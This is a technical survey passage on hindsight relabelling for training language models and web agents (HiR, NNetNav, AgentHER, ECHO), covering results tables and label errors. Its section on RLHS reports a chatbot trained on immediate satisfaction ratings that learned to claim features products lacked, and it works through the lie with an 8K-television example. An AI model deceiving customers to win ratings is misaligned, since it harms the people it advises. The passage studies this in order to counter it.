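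HiR can also combine partial successes. Its training instructions have about seven constraints on average. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 60% chance that all six responses to a seven-constraint instruction miss at least one constraint. The chance that all six miss a given constraint is less than 0.1%. One response may be short but informal and another formal but long, and HiR can use each as a positive example of the constraints it met. If the model never keeps a formal tone, however, HiR deletes that constraint every time, and the model is never trained on a rewarded formal summary.

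To choose which failures to replay, HiR gives each one the score

$$F(y) = H(y) + \lambda\, c(y)$$

where $H(y)$ is the model's uncertainty about each token, added up over the response, and $c(y)$ is the share of constraints met. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. Meeting four constraints out of five instead of three adds 0.4 to the score at the start and about 53 after 100 steps. HiR therefore favours varied responses early on and nearly correct ones later.

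Like relabelled robot data, the rewritten examples are off-policy, because the model wrote each response for a different instruction. For each token, HiR divides its probability under the new instruction by its old probability under the original one. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios of all the earlier tokens, but *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* shows that this is impractical over long sequences. In that robot study, the single-step ratio was biased but stable, with a median of 0.94. The median product over an attempt was about two trillionths, and training with the full product did worse than plain GRPO.

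### Results for instruction replay

Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared HiR with two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same data. One rewarded only responses that met every constraint, and the other rewarded the share of constraints met. They also tested a version of HiR that chose failures at random. The table shows how often responses met every constraint, averaged over the paper's seven benchmarks.

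| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Reward for meeting every constraint | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Reward for the share met | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| HiR, random failures | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| HiR | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

HiR beats the better baseline by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Replaying randomly chosen failures achieves between half and 70% of that lead, so most of the benefit comes from the rewriting and the rest from the choice of failures. HiR also seems to need less sampling, since the listed settings are six responses per instruction for HiR and eight for the baselines.

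DeepSeek-V3.1 judged style and coherence in both training and testing, so some of the gains on those constraints may reflect that model's biases. This can't explain the results on IFBench, where code checks responses against types of constraint chosen to be unfamiliar. HiR beat the share-based reward by about four points on that benchmark with all three models. The largest gain, from 35.8% to 84.9% for Llama on MulDimIF, is less impressive because some of the training data came from the same project as MulDimIF. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

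### Labelling web sessions afterwards

A web-browsing agent takes many actions before anyone can tell whether it has completed its task. Developers often train such agents on synthetic demonstrations, which they make by having a language model generate instructions for a website and an agent try to carry them out. But an instruction may be impossible to carry out, such as one to delete a post the user isn't allowed to delete, and the model can only generate tasks for features shown on the landing page.

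*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explores a website first and writes the instruction afterwards. A language model browses in the role of an imagined user. After every four actions, the same model, given a different prompt, writes an instruction that the session so far could have been following. With a third prompt, it judges whether the session fulfils that instruction. If so, NNetNav stores the session and instruction as a demonstration and continues, up to 40 actions. If not, it abandons the session. This rule assumes that complex tasks are made up of simpler ones, so a session that fulfils no sensible instruction after eight actions probably won't fulfil one later. On WebArena, a collection of self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, the rule ended more than 60% of sessions by the sixteenth action.

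The exploring model acted without the instruction, so some of its actions may be pointless. NNetNav returns to each page in the session and has the model choose a new action given the instruction. This removes some clumsy behaviour that hindsight imitation would copy, but the pages still come from the original route.

NNetNav's sessions had no goal, so there was no failed task to rewrite. Its labelling gives each session a first goal, whereas HiR replaces an existing one. With Llama-3.1-70B in every role, Murty and colleagues collected more than 10,000 demonstrations from 20 websites and used them to fine-tune the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate rose from 1.0% to 16.3% on WebArena and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 14.1% and 33.5%. The 16.3% and 35.2% scores came from different versions of the fine-tuned model, each trained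 on the websites in its own test. The version trained only on live sites scored 9.5% on WebArena, so much of what the agent learned was specific to particular websites.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the sessions. It used GPT-4o-mini to produce the demonstrations and also tested the agent on MiniWoB++, a set of simple artificial web pages.

| Training data | MiniWoB++ | WebArena |
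|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1.0% |
| Invented instructions, then sessions | 28% | 4.2% |
| NNetNav's instructions, with new sessions | 36% | 6.0% |
| NNetNav's instructions and sessions | 48% | 7.2% |

Better instructions account for part of the improvement. The rest comes from keeping the explored sessions, which presumably include tasks the agent could not have completed if given the instruction first. In another test, Murty and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on data it had produced itself, without help from a stronger model. Its success rate on WebArena rose from 1.0% to 5.3%, with all of the gain on two of the five websites, shopping and maps.

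### Relabelling and rewriting failed runs

Unlike NNetNav, *AgentHER* starts from failed tasks. GPT-3.5 attempted 612 WebArena tasks repeatedly, producing 3,000 failed runs and 500 successful ones. AgentHER discards runs with serious errors such as invented observations, lists what each remaining run achieved, and has a language model write a request that the run fulfils. It accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failed runs. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B did on 200 other WebArena tasks after different kinds of training.

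| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Failures marked as failures | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures given random instructions | 20.4% |
| AgentHER, imitation only | 24.0% |
| AgentHER in full | 26.5% |

Marking the failures as failures gained only 0.6 points over leaving them unmarked, but describing what they achieved made them more useful than the successes alone. This is some of the clearest evidence that an agent learns more from a descriptive label than from a bare "wrong". The full method also trains the model to prefer a run paired with its new request over the same run paired with its original one, much as HiR contrasts two instructions. Without that extra training, the method beat successes alone by 6.2 points. Random instructions also beat successes alone, by 2.6 points, so some of the benefit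 may come from seeing more web pages and valid actions, whatever the label.

Agents can also reuse failures without any change to their weights. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduced ECHO, which stores lessons in a written memory that the agent reads before its next task. After a run, a language model lists goals the agent could have reached and writes a short plan for each. In one example, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, so ECHO stored directions to the star. Hindsight experience replay keeps the recorded actions and changes only the goal, but ECHO can write plans for things the agent never did, such as picking up the star. If ECHO later finds a shorter plan for the same goal, it replaces the old one.

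Hu and colleagues tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten simulated buildings. Each had four rooms and four objects, and the agent received 16 requests to pick up an object, always starting from the same position. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. The test suits ECHO because each object is requested about four times, so a plan written after one request will often work for a later one.

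ECHO did less well on the other test, in which the agent answered 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues who each held part of the information. With ECHO, the agent used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than it did without memory, but its answers were less accurate than with Reflexion, which has the model write general advice to itself after each run. An agent that knows whom to ask can work faster and still combine the answers incorrectly.

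*AgentHER* adapted ECHO, a method designed for prompting, to produce training data. Qwen2.5-7B trained on that data scored 21.6% on the held-out WebArena tasks, compared with 26.5% when trained on AgentHER's data. The paper suggests that rewriting the steps can amplify errors in reasoning. Because the comparison uses the paper's own adaptation, it provides little evidence about how well ECHO works for prompting.

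### Wrong labels

A robot simulator measures where a block stopped, but a language model's account of a web session may be false. Three annotators checked samples of *AgentHER*'s WebArena labels without seeing the judges' scores. They accepted 97.1% of the labels that two different judge models had approved and 94.1% of those that one judge had approved. The samples contained only four and ten bad labels, so the benefit of a second judge is uncertain. The confidence threshold matters more, because without it 15% of the labels were invalid and the success rate fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. However, annotators considered 39% of the labels it rejected valid.

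Labelling models tend to describe an achievement even when there was none. In a robotics study, Xu and colleagues therefore let their vision-language model answer "Nothing" if the gripper never touched an object. The model could also answer "unsure" when judging whether an attempt fulfilled the new instruction, and it was given a list of the objects in the scene. Removing any one of these three measures slowed learning.

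Running the new task is a stronger check than asking another model about it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a system that writes a new task from a failed run and has the agent attempt it from the beginning. If the agent succeeds, the system records the approach as a recipe. This requires another run, which hindsight relabelling was meant to avoid, but it can expose tasks that sound feasible but aren't. Hu and colleagues tested ECHO in a similar way by giving an agent 40 of its plans, and the agent reached the goal with 34. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the plan, and only two plans contained impossible steps.

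### Easier tasks, and requests that nobody would make

A new label can accurately describe what the agent did and still train it on the wrong task. *SE-GA* (2026), on agents that operate phone apps, gives the example of an agent that had to find the next baseball game in BBC Sports and then create a reminder in Microsoft To Do. The agent failed, and the method changed the task to "Using BBC Sports, find out the next MLB game in the search bar." The new task omits the second app, which made the original difficult. It is also an odd request, since users care about the game, not the search bar.

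Relabelling favours easy tasks because agents complete them more often. Suppose an agent finds the game in 60 of 100 attempts and then creates the reminder in six of those. Relabelling produces 54 examples of the search alone, alongside the six complete successes, so 90% of the positive examples end before the difficult part. *Hindsight Planner* (2024) makes the more general point that relabelled data train a policy for the tasks its attempts happened to complete, which may differ from the tasks that matter in daily life, and that the policy can be suboptimal when data are limited.

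How much harm this does depends on whether the easy tasks are parts of the hard one and whether training still includes the original task. Xu and colleagues' robot could not close a microwave at first, but their method relabelled some of its attempts as "Pull the microwave door open" and "Put the mug inside the microwave". These tasks involve the same objects but have different aims, and the second could have taught the robot to reach for the mug whenever it saw the microwave. Instead, when told to close the microwave, the robot stopped reaching for the mug as its success rate rose from 0% to 94%. Their method always trains on the original instruction as well, and it relabels only groups with an average reward below 0.8, which worked better than relabelling every group.

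They also adapted hindsight instruction relabelling to the robot, training it with a contrastive loss to imitate each relabelled attempt. After 20 training steps, the robot succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% with GRPO and 29.1% with their own method. The adaptation may explain some of this gap, but the new labels weren't enough on their own.

For web agents, the evidence on drift is indirect. *AgentHER* tells its labelling model to write natural requests that are as complex as the originals. When the paper groups tasks by meaning, the relabelled ones cover 14 of 18 types and the successful runs cover 11, so relabelling broadened the subject matter. The grouping doesn't measure difficulty, however, so a one-step price check can fall into the same group as a long comparison. Repeating the process brought diminishing returns. Success rose from 17.8% to 26.5% in the first round,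 then to 27.9% and 28.2% in the next two, as the better agent's remaining failures became harder to relabel.

HiR is less prone to unrealistic requests, because a user's instruction usually still makes sense with a few constraints removed. It is as likely as the others to drift towards easy tasks. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the first will appear in far more of the rewritten instructions. Training on the full instructions counteracts this only once some responses start to meet them.

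Some recent methods try to keep more of the original task. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) describes an agent's whole route instead of just its endpoint and checks that the description matches, so a long failed attempt can still yield a long instruction. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) keeps the original goal and adds helpful information to the prompt before the attempt, which gives the model a better chance of success. It then corrects the update to apply to the original prompt. Like the partial solutions that Qu and colleagues showed their model, this keeps the hard problem but requires someone to have the information.

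### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

Unlike hindsight relabelling, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) keeps the original goal and changes when evaluators give feedback. If a customer asks a chatbot for an 8K television, for example, training still scores the chatbot's advice against that request.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, were concerned with advice that pleases people at first and lets them down later. An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In their notation, slightly simplified, the two kinds of feedback estimate

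$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have 8K resolution, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the customer can expect from acting on $z$. The first average uses the customer's beliefs $b$, which depend on what the chatbot said. The second uses the probabilities $P^W$ from a separate simulation in which the conversation doesn't count as evidence about the products.

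Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot honestly says that no model has 8K, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If it lies and makes the customer 90% confident that the cheapest model has 8K, the customer expects a benefit of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but gets −1. The lie would therefore be rated above the honest answer if feedback were collected right after the conversation, but below it if feedback were collected once the customer had seen the result of the purchase.

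The simulation may be wrong about a product, and training would then reward bad advice. But nothing the chatbot tells the customer can make the simulation less accurate, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people.

### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built three kinds of consultation: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on university courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot sees a table with the prices and features of three products. The customer has one requirement and must ask the chatbot about the features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbot, chooses a product or buys nothing, and then picks which of two such consultations it prefers.

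With immediate feedback, the customer makes this comparison before learning anything more. With partial hindsight, the customer first learns part of the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With "oracle" hindsight, the customer first learns everything. Each kind of consultation supplied 10,000 training comparisons, and the team trained Llama models on them with both PPO and direct preference optimisation.

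They measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 and calculated actual benefit, which they call true utility, by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the requirement is 8K and the only two televisions that have it cost $1,000 and $1,250, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.8.

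With PPO and immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With partial hindsight, both measures rose. The advantage extended to other subjects, although the training covered only shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average score for avoiding false statements was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

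The paper calls the immediate-feedback method RLHF, but a language model gave the feedback for both methods. Human customers might be either more or less suspicious of exaggerated claims.

### The human study

For the final test, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

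| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The ratings diverged once buyers learned what they had bought.

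The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so participants in the same scenario and group drew on the same set of answers. The paper's significance tests, with p-values as low as 4 in a billion, apparently treat every participant as independent and so probably overstate the certainty. Still, Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training did consistently better across the ten scenarios. A greater limitation is that participants spent no money and pursued requirements that the researchers had assigned. The outcome could also be looked up in a table. The consequences of medical or career advice may take years to appear and have many causes, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture such consequences.

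RLHS makes the evaluator's judgement more accurate, but it does not make rewards less delayed or less sparse. The evaluator still gives one judgement for the whole consultation, and gives it later than in ordinary RLHF, so identifying the sentence that misled the customer is just as hard with PPO. Better credit assignment cannot make the judgement more accurate. A method that traced immediate satisfaction perfectly to individual tokens would only make the chatbot better at deceiving customers.

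Developers can also wait for real reactions instead of simulating them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message as feedback. If a model writes a paragraph and the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the method uses that reply to assign credit to each token, much as Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation does. But a follow-up message reveals a mistake only if the user has noticed it, and the customer who believes that the television has 8K resolution will probably just thank the model.
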